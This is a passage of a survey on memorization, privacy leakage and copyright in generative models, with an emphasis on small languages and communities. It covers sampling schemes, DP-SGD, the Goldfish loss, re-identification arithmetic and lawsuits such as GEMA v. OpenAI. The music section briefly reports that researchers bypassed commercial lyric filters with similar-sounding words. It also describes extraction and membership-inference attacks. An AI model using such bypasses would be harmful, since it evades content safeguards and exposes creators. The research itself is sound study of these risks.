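4. Sort the people by number of training images and find the first point where the average score jumps.

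They did the same for a second set of people and for two sets of art styles, mostly named after artists.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical styles | Modern styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The paper summarizes these thresholds as 200 to 600 images and concludes that models cannot imitate anything with fewer than 200. Three of the style thresholds are below 200, so that conclusion is too strong for art. People's judgments agreed with the celebrity threshold in 82.5% of cases. Only one art expert checked the styles, rating 20 of them.

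A threshold of this kind describes a group and doesn't guarantee protection for any one person in it. It counts every image equally, but solo portraits seem to help a model more than group photographs. Politicians had about twice as many solo images as celebrities, which may explain why the politicians' threshold was lower. Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 images but was alone in only six, and the model produced a poor likeness of her. Counting by name can also miss images. The actor Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172, but there were another 12,177 under the spelling Thandie.

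Later models show a similar link between fame and likeness. In *NAMESAKES*, Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) prompted two versions each of Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1 with the names of 1,269 people who have Wikipedia pages. The more often people viewed a person's page, the more the generated faces resembled that person, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.53. For the least-viewed tenth, a test based on how consistent and distinctive the generated faces were barely distinguished real names from invented ones. The models had apparently made up faces to suit the names, so a person with an unfamiliar name may get a stereotyped face instead of a likeness, which is a different problem from memorization.

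Alper and colleagues leave open whether models memorize some demographic groups more than others. Their sample included 938 White people, 73 Black people and three Indigenous people. The software's similarity scores also matched human judgments less closely for Black and Asian people (correlations of 0.44 and 0.36) than for White people (0.74). A lower similarity score for a minority group could therefore be a measurement error.

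Someone with few photographs online is thus fairly safe from imitation by a model that has not been fine-tuned. The protection is weaker if someone fine-tunes the model, because methods such as DreamBooth can teach it a face from a handful of pictures. Verma and colleagues did not test fine-tuning. A model can also copy a particular photograph of a person without being able to produce their likeness in general. Given only the name Ann Graham Lotz, Stable Diffusion reproduced a published portrait of her almost exactly. The closest evidence on photographs that appear online only once is the outlier test, in which Imagen copied a few pictures and Stable Diffusion copied none.

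An artistic genre can be above the threshold even if none of its artists are. Thirty painters with 50 pictures each have 1,500 between them, which may be enough for a model to imitate their shared style even if 50 are too few to imitate any one painter's. Verma and colleagues did not test the threshold for genres.

### Music and voices

Music generators can also reproduce their training data. According to *Bob's Confetti* (2025), earlier researchers got exact or nearly exact fragments from the model MusicGen by prompting it with training recordings. Others found that inaudible watermarks in training audio reappeared in a model's output. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) describes an attack by Roh and colleagues, who got the song generator YuE to replicate songs by giving it the songs' lyrics. They also bypassed commercial systems' lyric filters by substituting similar-sounding words.

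*YuE* (2025) reports that the model's developers found little copying in their own test. They prompted the model with original lyrics and 30 seconds of audio, then compared 1,200 generated samples with training songs. The highest 1% of similarity scores were well below those of known cover versions. But a genre that made up 0.5% of those samples would contribute only six, so copying confined to that genre would hardly affect the overall distribution of scores.

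*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) reports a stricter audit of a system that generates single instrumental or vocal parts and keeps a list of whose music it drew on. Software searched the training data for matches, and listeners judged the closest ones. They found one reproduced recording whose rights holders were missing from the list. The audit did not count copies whose rights holders were already listed, so the total number of copies may be higher.

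None of these figures compares genres, so they cannot show whether models copy small genres more. The closest evidence is about the size of the whole training set. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) cites a finding that audio diffusion models memorize more as their training sets shrink, which agrees with the results for faces and X-rays. A model trained only on a small genre is therefore probably at greater risk of memorizing it, but the finding is only weak evidence about a small genre within a large collection.

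The thresholds for faces and styles are numbers of images, so they can't be applied to voices, where a single recording can contain an hour of one person's speech or singing.

A comparison of genres would also need to separate copied recordings from copied tunes. In many folk traditions, dozens of performers record the same melody. A model that reproduces the melody may have learned it from all of them, and a melody-matching program could count this as copying even if the model didn't reproduce anyone's recording. Only a match in the sound of the performance would point to a particular musician.

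## Training interventions: data balancing and limits on memorization

Developers who want a model to work in small languages usually train it on the available text many times, which gives the model more chances to memorize that text. Differentially private training, which adds random noise, and the Goldfish loss, which skips some tokens, both greatly reduce verbatim extraction. But private training lowers accuracy most for rare groups, and the Goldfish loss does little against membership inference. Researchers have seldom measured how these methods change leakage for each group.

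### Temperature sampling

If developers trained on each language in proportion to its text, a model would see very little of most languages. Many therefore use temperature sampling, which raises each language's natural share of the data, *p*, to a power α and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$q_l = \frac{p_l^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

When languages are sampled in proportion to their natural share raised to a power α, every language keeps its natural share at α = 1, and all languages get the same share at α = 0. Google's multilingual model mT5 used an α of about 0.3, as Chung, Constant and colleagues (2023) note in *UniMax*.

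Suppose English has 1,000 billion tokens, a small language has 0.1 billion, and the developer trains a model on 1,000 billion tokens in total. If each language is sampled in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.3, English gets only about 16 times as much training as the small language, although it has 10,000 times as much text. The small language therefore gets 5.9% of the training, or 59 billion tokens. Since only 0.1 billion exist, the model trains on each of them about 590 times, while it trains on 94% of the English text once.

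Real collections are even more uneven. In mC4, the web collection used to train mT5, English has over 92,000 times as many characters as Yoruba, a West African language. Under mT5's settings, training passes over the data for the smallest languages more than 100 times.

An extra epoch should raise verbatim extraction much as an extra copy of the text does. Copies on other websites lower a page's counterfactual memorization score, but extra epochs can raise it, because removing a document also removes all 590 repetitions of it. Repeated epochs can therefore raise verbatim extraction, counterfactual memorization and the success of membership inference together.

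### Capping the epochs

Chung and colleagues propose a method called UniMax, which divides training as equally as possible between languages without exceeding a set number of epochs for any of them:

1. Sort the languages from the smallest to the largest.
2. Divide the remaining training budget equally among the languages not yet dealt with.
3. If the equal share would take the current language over the cap, give it only as many tokens as the cap allows. Otherwise, give it the equal share.
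4. Subtract those tokens from the budget and go on to the next language.

The table applies a cap of four epochs to the example above.

| Method | Small language | English |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shares | 0.1 billion tokens (1 epoch) | 999.9 billion (1 epoch) |
| Power of 0.3 | 59 billion (590 epochs) | 941 billion (0.94 epochs) |
| UniMax, at most four epochs | 0.4 billion (4 epochs) | 999.6 billion (1 epoch) |

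The cap prevents almost all the repetition, but it reduces the small language's share of training from 5.9% to 0.04%. UniMax mainly benefits large languages other than English. For example, mC4 has 70 times as much English as Chinese. mT5 trained on 3.4 times as much English as Chinese, whereas UniMax would give the two languages equal shares as long as Chinese stayed under the cap.

### Evidence on repeated epochs

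Chung and colleagues trained models of three sizes with a power of 0.3 and tracked their loss on unseen Yoruba text. The smallest model showed no obvious problem. The largest model's loss clearly began to rise, a sign that it was overfitting, or getting better at the Yoruba text it had trained on and worse at other Yoruba text. In a longer run, the smallest model also began to overfit after about 300,000 steps. By then it had used about a seventh of mT5's budget, so it had probably gone through the Yoruba text at least 15 times, far fewer than 590.

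On a question-answering test in nine languages, UniMax did better on average than sampling by natural shares or by shares raised to the power of 0.3. It did better in Swahili than the power of 0.3, even though it trained on less Swahili. Caps of one, five and ten epochs gave scores of 82.2, 81.5 and 81.8, so allowing repetition brought no benefit. But the nine languages don't include Yoruba or any language nearly as small. With a large budget and a cap of one epoch, a model would train on almost no text in the smallest languages, as Chung and colleagues acknowledge.

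They give memorization as one reason for the cap, but did not measure it. Overfitting is indirect evidence, because a simple membership inference attack detects the gap between a model's loss on training text and its loss on unseen text. This suggests that heavy upsampling makes writers in the smallest languages easier to identify, especially in large models.

### Upsampling by duplicate count

A developer can also decide which documents within a language to repeat. *FineWeb2* kept one document from each cluster of near-duplicates and recorded the cluster's original size. It then measured the share of documents that its quality filters removed at each cluster size. In French and most of the other languages examined, this share was highest for documents with no duplicates and for those with the most duplicates.

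They used these removal rates to set how many times each document is repeated. Documents from the cluster size with the lowest removal rate appear ten times, and documents from any size with an above-average rate appear once. Suppose the filters remove 60% of documents overall and 40% at the best cluster size. A cluster size with a removal rate of 50% is halfway between, so its documents appear five or six times. An earlier scheme by other researchers repeated the most duplicated documents the most, which would probably have made the extraction problem worse.

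This upsampling improved scores in the nine languages they tested, from Chinese to Swahili, with a separate model for each language. They did not report its effect on leakage. Upsampling reverses part of the deduplication, so it probably makes the repeated documents easier to extract. A document with no duplicates, such as a forum post, usually appears only once, so it should be little affected.

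Repetitions from duplicate documents and from epochs also multiply. If a developer applies a cap of four epochs to a collection in which some documents already appear ten times, the model trains on those documents 40 times. A cap protects them only if it limits the total number of times the model trains on the original text, including every copy.

### New text and related languages

Collecting new text gives a model new evidence about the language, which repeating existing text does not. New text from other writers should therefore lower the counterfactual scores of the existing texts, and the onion study suggests it would also make them harder to identify. But it may not prevent extraction, which became easier when Borkar and colleagues added more email addresses.

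Related languages can supply grammar and vocabulary when no new text exists. Chung and colleagues compared a model trained on natural language shares, where English made up 47.7% of training, with one trained under UniMax, where English made up 1%. The first model's English score was only 1% better. They attribute the small difference to what the UniMax model learned from the other languages.

They also cite research in which German and Russian were better than English as a source for other languages. But languages share a model's limited capacity, so adding more can lower accuracy. These studies measured accuracy, not leakage.

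### How private training works

The standard method of private training, called DP-SGD, limits the influence of each example at every step. For each example, the software calculates a gradient, which is the change to the model's parameters that would most quickly reduce the loss on that example. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit *S*, adds up the gradients and adds random noise:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right)$$

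Here *B* is the number of examples the model processes together in a batch. Because no example can contribute more than *S*, noise proportional to *S* can hide whether any particular example was included. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues found that this method prevented a small language model from memorizing a planted canary, although the best private model had a 10% higher loss on unseen text.

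Both steps affect rare groups more than common ones. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They reduced the number of training images of the digit 8 to 500, compared with several thousand for each of the other digits. Early in ordinary training, gradients averaged a length of 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the other digits, because the model had more left to learn about the 8s. Limiting gradients to a length of 1 reduces the influence of a gradient of length 3 by two thirds and one of length 12 by eleven twelfths. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the noise easily obscured what they had in common.

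Without private training, the model correctly classified 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s. Shortening the gradients without adding noise lowered accuracy on the 8s to 93%. With both shortening and noise, at ε = 6.23, accuracy was 77% on the 8s but still 98% on the 2s. This agrees with Feldman's prediction that limiting memorization reduces accuracy more for small groups.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern for people. They trained one model to recognize gender from 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces, and another to judge the mood of 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. In both cases, private training reduced accuracy more for the smaller group. The tweet result is somewhat artificial, because the private model learned the task only after they marked 90% of the tweets with an emoji that revealed the mood.

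A private model's accuracy on a group depends on more than the group's size. In a collection of wildlife photographs, reptiles were fairly rare, but the private model still recognized them well. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained private models to predict the next word in Reddit posts, the models mostly predicted very common words, which helped users with tiny vocabularies and hurt those with moderately large ones.

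Upsampling the small group is a problematic remedy because repeating an example breaks the privacy guarantee's assumption that each example has only a limited influence. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) instead adjusts the gradient limit for each group, which reduced the accuracy gap in its experiments. *Privacy at a Price* (2024) reports that PATE, a private method that combines the votes of many separately trained models, has milder effects on small groups.

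### Leakage gaps after private training

Differential privacy gives every record the same guarantee, but the actual leakage can be well below the limit and can differ between groups. If δ is negligible, the difference between an attack's true-positive rate and its false-positive rate cannot exceed

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

This is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, so all groups are almost equally safe. At ε = 2 it is 0.76, which would allow one group to be badly exposed while another was hardly exposed.

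*Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2019) found that minority groups in unbalanced datasets faced a higher risk of membership inference. In *Privacy for All*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2020) tested whether private training closes such gaps. They trained decision trees, which classify a record through a series of questions about it, on four datasets of personal records. They compared the share of each group's training records that an attack identified, between men and women and between Black people and everyone else.

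Private training made the attack less precise overall, but gaps between groups remained and sometimes widened. In hospital records, the gap between men and women grew from almost zero to as much as 0.2. Even before private training, smaller groups were not consistently worse off. Men were the majority in all four datasets, but the attack found a larger share of the men in two and a larger share of the women in the other two.

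The widening gaps are weak evidence because the comparison leaves out false positives. An attack that flags 80% of women and 60% of men, whether or not they were in the training data, has a gap of 0.2 but reveals nothing about who was in it. Similarly, in one of the datasets, the attack found more training records as the noise increased only because it flagged more records of every kind.

*Privacy for All* also balances the data to reduce leakage gaps. The method deletes records until the groups have more similar combinations of features, such as age and education. This greatly reduced the gaps, with or without private training. But the method thins out combinations that are much more common in one group than in the others, and the onion study suggests that deleting records can expose the remaining records that most resemble them.

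Making a private model fairer can also weaken privacy. *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment* (2022) cites one study in which fairness constraints raised the privacy loss of certain groups, and another in which over-represented groups lost more privacy than others.

### VaultGemma and rare facts

Private training now works for language models of moderate size. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, which has 1 billion parameters and was then the largest open-weight language model trained privately from the start. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has also privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters.

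Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) tested the model in *VaultGemma* by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checking whether its output matched the next 50. They found no matches, even allowing for small differences. The improvement in verbatim extraction is small, because *Gemma 2* (2024) reports a rate below 0.1% for ordinary models trained on the same data mixture. That mixture is mostly English, and the test does not compare languages or communities. We could learn little about a language with only twenty passages from an average over a million.

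VaultGemma guarantees ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Some documents appear up to seven times in the training data, and ε adds up across appearances. For a document that appears seven times, the bound rises to 14, which allows a factor of *e* to the power 14, or about 1.2 million, and gives no real protection. The actual leakage may be far lower than this worst case. A long letter also takes up several sequences. It takes up more in a language whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces, so the same letter may have a weaker guarantee in a small language than in English.

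The loss of accuracy is large, especially for facts. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and 6.0% for GPT-2 XL from 2019. The gap was narrower on easy school science questions, where VaultGemma scored 51.8% and Gemma 3 1B scored 71.3%.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined the loss of facts by having models write Wikipedia articles and checking the claims. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were supported, compared with 50.3% for an ordinary Gemma 2 model with twice as many parameters. GPT-2 XL reached 39.1%, although it predates those articles. When VaultGemma had not learned a fact, it often made one up.

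They then trained the much smaller GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without private training, the model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per epoch for the model to learn it. At ε = 13 or less, the model did not learn even the facts that appeared 60 times per epoch, or 900 times over 15 epochs.

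These thresholds don't apply directly to larger models. VaultGemma learned some facts at ε = 2, probably because it trained on about half a million sequences at a time, which makes the noise small compared with what the sequences have in common. But the general result still matters for small communities, because a village's history or a minority writer's biography may appear on only a few pages, and a private model is more likely to get it wrong than the history of a capital city. However, Ramesh and colleagues varied only how often a fact appeared and did not compare facts about different communities.

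### The Goldfish loss

The Goldfish loss is a simpler method that aims only to prevent verbatim extraction. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), who introduced it in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, leave some tokens out of the loss calculation:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i \log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

*G_i* is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |*G*| is the number of tokens not skipped. Suppose the software skips "watering" in the line about the chapel key. The model still reads the word and learns that "can" comes after it, but is not trained to predict "watering" after "the blue". A tester who prompts the model with the start of the line will probably get a different word at that point.

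The software uses the preceding 13 tokens to decide whether to skip a token, so it skips the same tokens in every copy of a passage. If it skipped different tokens each time, the model would learn them all after enough copies. Hans and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.999 to each token it has memorized. It would reproduce a 256-token passage 77% of the time. If it had to guess every third token, with a 0.95 probability of being right each time, the rate would fall to about 1%.

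In an extreme test of the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the loss calculation, researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 English Wikipedia articles for 100 epochs. The model memorized 84 of the articles word for word with the ordinary loss, but none when a quarter of the tokens were left out. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that leaving out only 2% of tokens also reduces memorization. After 128 exposures, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model reproduced most test passages almost perfectly, with overlap scores above 0.95, whereas models trained with the Goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. In both studies, scores on standard benchmarks were about the same as with ordinary training.

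Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) have since used a variant of the method to train the multilingual Apertus models, which have 8 and 70 billion parameters. About 40% of the training data is not in English, and the data cover 1,811 languages. *Apertus* reports that the method strongly suppressed verbatim recall even after 128 exposures.

This makes the Goldfish loss a promising complement to upsampling, but it leaves several risks:

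- *Membership inference.* Hans and colleagues found that such attacks still work, with only slightly lower accuracy. The model learns most of each text, so its counterfactual scores probably remain high too.
- *Short personal details.* If the software skips one token in four, a detail of four tokens has a 32% chance of losing none of them. If it skips one in fifty, the chance is 92%.
- *Altered copies.* If one website adds a verse number after every 20 tokens of a Bible translation, the numbers change the preceding context for 13 of every 20 tokens. The software may then skip different tokens on that website than on others, and the model can learn the complete verses from the two versions together. Inconsistent spelling would have the same effect.

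Skipping tokens may also hurt learning more in small languages. Hans and colleagues found that a model that skipped a quarter of its tokens needed more training to reach the same loss on unseen text. For English, a developer can make up the difference with more text. In a language with 100 million tokens, the model would never be trained directly to predict 25 million of them, however many epochs it trained for. Skipping 2% would reduce this to 2 million. The experiment with 100 articles used only English, so it can't show whether the protection or the harm to learning varies between languages.

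### Quality filters

Before training, developers use software to filter out text that seems low-quality or in the wrong language. These filters can remove genuine text in dialects and small languages, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

For the UniMax training data, Chung and colleagues raised the minimum confidence with which software had to identify a document's language from 70% to 95%. This removed 6.1% of documents overall, but 86% of those labelled as Welsh, 85% of those labelled as Sindhi and 84% of those labelled as Luxembourgish. Many of the removed documents were probably mislabelled. In the original collection, only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi were well-formed Marathi, and spot checks in several languages found fewer errors after the change. But Chung and colleagues do not report how much genuine Welsh was lost. Dialect writing and posts that mix Welsh and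 English would probably get low confidence scores.

*FineWeb2* sets a separate confidence threshold for each language, which can be as low as 30% where the language-identification software is often unsure. For small languages with many mislabelled documents, it also requires documents to contain words that are common in the language and uncommon in others. This rule is too strict for English-based pidgins, which share much of their vocabulary with English, so *FineWeb2* also keeps documents whose web address contains a term related to the language, such as its name. A pidgin post on a general discussion site could still be removed, because the site's address may not contain such a term.

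Other filters check features such as word length, repetition and punctuation. *FineWeb2* bases several of its thresholds on each language's Wikipedia or, if there is none, on a collection in which the only clean text is often the Bible. A forum post in dialect may have little punctuation and resemble neither source, so in some languages these filters may be more likely to keep scripture than everyday writing.

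Filtering out documents that contain listed offensive words can cause similar losses. Chung and colleagues found that some entries on mC4's lists also matched parts of ordinary Chinese and Japanese words. Dropping the entries that had removed more than 10% of a language's documents more than doubled the amount of Chinese text.

Neither group measured how filtering affects leakage. Removed text cannot leak from the model, but the remaining text may become more exposed. Suppose a filter removes half of the small language's 0.1 billion tokens. With a power of 0.3, the language's share of training falls only from 5.9% to 4.9%, so the model goes through the remaining text about 975 times instead of 590. With a cap of four epochs, it would still go through that text only four times.

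## Who bears the cost

The harm to a group depends only partly on how often a model memorizes the group's data. A chatbot could recite a bestseller thousands of times without much reducing its author's sales, while a single leaked diagnosis could lead to a patient losing a job. The harm also depends on whether the people affected find out and can do anything about it. The best-documented copying harms famous authors and composers, who also have the best means of redress. For small communities, the best-documented harm is poor output. Leaks of personal details could hurt them more, but most of the evidence for that is indirect.

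### People whose details leak

A text can identify someone without containing a name. Suppose a model reproduces a forum post in which "a nurse in the town" describes a struggle with depression, and suppose that one person in 300 is a nurse. In a community of 300, the writer has about one fellow nurse on average, so anyone who picks a local nurse at random has a good chance of picking the writer. A city of 300,000 has about 1,000 nurses. If each of the other residents fits the description with probability *q*, the chance of picking the right person among *N* residents is

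$$\frac{1-(1-q)^N}{Nq}$$

| Description | Share of residents it fits | Community of 300 | City of 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse in the town | 1 in 300 | 63% | 0.1% |
| A nurse who moved there last year | 1 in 3,000 | 95% | 1% |

These figures are for a stranger with a list of local nurses. Neighbours would identify the nurse more reliably, because they may also know who has been off work. Many small communities have one clinic with one nurse, which makes the identification certain.

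The language of a text can narrow down who wrote it as much as a place name can. An English post about "the town" could come from thousands of towns, but a post in Nadëb, an Indigenous language of Brazil, probably comes from one of a few hundred people. Cavalin and colleagues cite 2010 census figures of 326 speakers for Nadëb and fewer than 300 for eight of the 39 languages in their study. The true numbers may be higher, because the figures cover only people who speak the language at home on Indigenous land in Brazil. Even so, deleting names and places from such a post would do little to hide its writer.

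A language can have little text and still have many speakers. Fongbe, a language of Benin, has limited text online but about 2 million speakers, according to *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026). If one in 300 of them is a nurse, about 6,700 nurses speak it.

Any one post is unlikely to leak this way, because text that appears only once can seldom be extracted. Membership inference works better on rare text, but the attacker must already have the post.

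When a model leaks text in a language few people read, the writer will seldom notice, because the text appears in someone else's chat. Developers are also unlikely to notice if none of their testers reads the language. Few strangers can read the text, which offers some protection, but the people who can are the writer's neighbours and relatives.

Redress is also difficult. People in the EU can ask a company to delete their personal data, but how this applies to a trained model depends partly on whether anyone can still extract the data from it. A successful request may also leave similar people more exposed, as the onion study found for photographs. Researchers have extracted email addresses and phone numbers from models, but the claim that an unnamed post could be linked to a particular villager is an inference from the arithmetic above.

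### Songs and photographs in court

Models reproduce popular works the most, and the leading court cases also involve popular works. In November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I largely upheld a claim by GEMA, the German collecting society for music, against two companies in the OpenAI group. The case concerned lyrics by nine well-known German authors, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). GEMA argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple queries.

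The Munich Regional Court treated both the memorization and the output as acts of reproduction under copyright law. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that the legal exception for text and data mining covered preparing the training data but not training the model. The case is now before a higher court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

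GEMA lost one claim, that the chatbot violated the authors' personality rights when it attributed altered lyrics to them. This loss may matter more to lesser-known writers, because a model trained on few copies of a song is more likely to garble it than to recite it. The song's author could then find a wrong version circulating under their name, and this ruling would offer little help.

In July 2026, GEMA also largely won a case in Munich against Suno, a company whose software generates songs. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) lists the six works at issue, which include "Forever Young", "Rasputin" and "Daddy Cool". GEMA prompted the software with only the title, lyrics and style of each song. It ran identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and documented the outputs most similar to the originals. The court found that the model had memorized the songs, though Suno can still appeal.

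Repeating a prompt 176 times gives a 90% chance of finding a copy that the model produces only 1.3% of the time. A composer in a small genre could run the same test, but would first have to suspect the copying and then pay a lawyer. GEMA can do both for its members.

The Suno case also concerned only the compositions, not the recordings. In many folk traditions, nobody owns the tune, so the performer's rights in the recording may be the only rights. A folk singer whose recording a model copied would therefore need a different claim from the one GEMA won.

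The High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, also in November 2025. Getty, a picture agency, accepted during the case that it had no evidence of training in the UK. It dropped its claims about training and outputs, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. On the remaining question, the judge held that the Stable Diffusion model itself was not an "infringing copy", because its parameters do not store any of the training images, according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK*.

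The judge's description is probably right for most photographs, but it is too broad as a general statement about the technology, because researchers had already extracted some of the model's most duplicated training pictures.

The judge did find that early versions of the model often generated watermarks. An agency is more likely to find its logo in a model's output than a photographer is to find a particular picture, because the same watermark appears on many of the agency's pictures and an individual photograph may appear only once. Getty has permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025), and the Court of Appeal scheduled a hearing for 10 November 2026.

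Chatbots can also copy text that they have not memorized. On 3 November 2026, an Advocate General of the EU's highest court gave an opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Advocate General concluded that chatbots may infringe press publishers' rights when they retrieve articles in real time. The opinion is advisory, and the court has not yet ruled. A small newspaper could lose readers to chatbots that retrieve its articles, even if no model ever memorized them.

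Some companies are now buying licences. Soon after the Munich judgment, Suno announced a deal with the music rights manager BMG. Such deals mainly benefit people whose work is in a large catalogue. *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a licensing economy may not settle whether creators consent or how they share the revenue.

### Which books the Anthropic settlement covers

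The largest copyright settlement in the US concerns piracy, not memorization. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion for downloading books from two pirate libraries, and a federal court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic says it trained none of its commercially released models on either library. The settlement is still relevant because its eligibility rules are a test of whether compensation reaches authors who write in small languages.

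To be covered by the *Bartz v. Anthropic* settlement, a book needed an ISBN or an ASIN, the identifiers that publishers and Amazon use. Its owner also had to register it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Anthropic downloaded about 7 million copies, but the final list has 482,460 works. The Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* (2025) explains that the copies left out include duplicates, unregistered books and foreign editions, which often lack an ISBN or a US registration.

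Eight Italian publishers were among those who asked the court to widen the list. *[Proposed] Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), a draft order filed in March 2026, gives the reasons for keeping it narrow. Registered works are presumed to have valid copyrights and qualify for statutory damages, which an owner can claim without proving a loss. Identifiers make each book's registration easy to find, while matching by author or title would be expensive and prone to error. The draft adds that anyone can register a work, so the rules do not exclude foreign publishers or authors who write in other languages. The judge overruled all the objections, according to *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026).

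The rules do not distinguish between languages, but they probably affect them unequally. Copyright does not depend on registration, so authors abroad have little reason to register in the US. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* notes that they are less likely to have registered. The European Writers’ Council's *EWC stays cautious on the Anthropic settlement proposal for U.S. copyright claims* (2025) says that the covered titles include works by only a few translated European writers.

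A novel published in the Faroe Islands would probably have an ISBN but no US registration. The registration rule therefore probably excluded more small-language books than the identifier rule did, although a booklet printed by a village school might have neither. The totals don't separate languages, so the number of small-language books excluded is unknown.

Most owners of listed books filed claims. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports claims for 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list, whereas typical participation in class actions is below 10% by some estimates. Notices reached owners associated with 99.5% of the works. The remaining 0.5% is about 2,400 works, which could include every small-language title on the list. Barone's *An important message from our US member NWU regarding the Anthropic settlement* relays a warning that authors outside the US were unlikely to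 hear from the administrators or receive money unless they filed a claim.

A translator who received a lump sum and has no right to royalties gets nothing from the settlement. Contributors to an anthology probably get nothing either, because the publisher's registration usually covers only the collection as a whole. These rules may affect small literatures more than most, because they often reach outside readers through translations and anthologies.

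All authors keep any claims about what Anthropic's models output, and those whose books are not on the list keep all their other claims too. But the right to sue may be worth little to an author who writes in a small language. Without timely registration, the author cannot get statutory damages in the US and has to prove a loss or the infringer's profits. If a model reproduces a novel and the author loses 200 sales at $2 each, the provable loss is $400. The settlement pays about $3,000 per book, which the author usually shares with a publisher.

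### Faces and voices

Laws on likeness mostly deal with imitation, whether or not a model has memorized a particular photograph or recording. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers every individual's voice and simulations of it. It also applies to software whose main purpose is to produce unauthorized likenesses. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the person shown, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

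Other laws favour people who are already famous. English law has traditionally recognized no general right to one's own image. A celebrity can sometimes sue over a false endorsement, but the claim depends on having a commercial reputation, which few private people have.

Ordinary image models imitate famous people most easily, but fine-tuning extends the risk to everyone else. A star has managers and fans who report fakes, while a singer with 500 listeners may never learn that someone has cloned their voice. A convincing fake could do more damage in a small community, where most people know the person it imitates, but this too is an inference.

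### Communities whose language a model learns

A community may object to a developer's use of its language even if the model memorizes none of the text. The usual complaints are that nobody asked for the community's consent and that outsiders get most of the profit. Deduplication and private training don't address either complaint.

*Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra, 2026) describes how West African communities contributed text that made commercial models more valuable, often without explicit consent, and now have to pay to use what the models learned from it. The researchers tried to recover some of that knowledge by asking each of two models for stories, letters, dialogues and other kinds of text in Hausa and Fongbe, using 150 prompts per language.

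| | Hausa | Fongbe |
|---|---|---|
| Usable words per request, GPT-4o mini | 154.6 | 57.2 |
| Usable words per request, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini outputs identified as the right language | 100% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash outputs identified as the right language | 89% | 63% |

GPT-4o mini produced 23,192 usable words of Hausa and 8,574 of Fongbe for less than ten cents. But the language-identification software checked only whether a text was in the right language, and no native speaker assessed the quality. Both models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better.

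The researchers also checked for copying by comparing short sequences of letters in the Hausa output with those in a collection the models may have trained on. The similarity was low, so wholesale copying is unlikely. But the test is weak at detecting single copied passages, because a 100-word paragraph would make up only 0.4% of GPT-4o mini's Hausa output and would hardly change the score. The researchers did not run the test for Fongbe.

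Adjovi and colleagues plan to release the text under a licence that lets anyone use it, including the companies whose models produced it. This could benefit speakers but would give them no control. The CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, call for both benefit and control. Copyright and privacy law mostly give rights to individuals, while these principles would also give Indigenous peoples a say over data about their members, languages and knowledge. The principles are not law, so a community usually needs a contract or a licence to enforce them.

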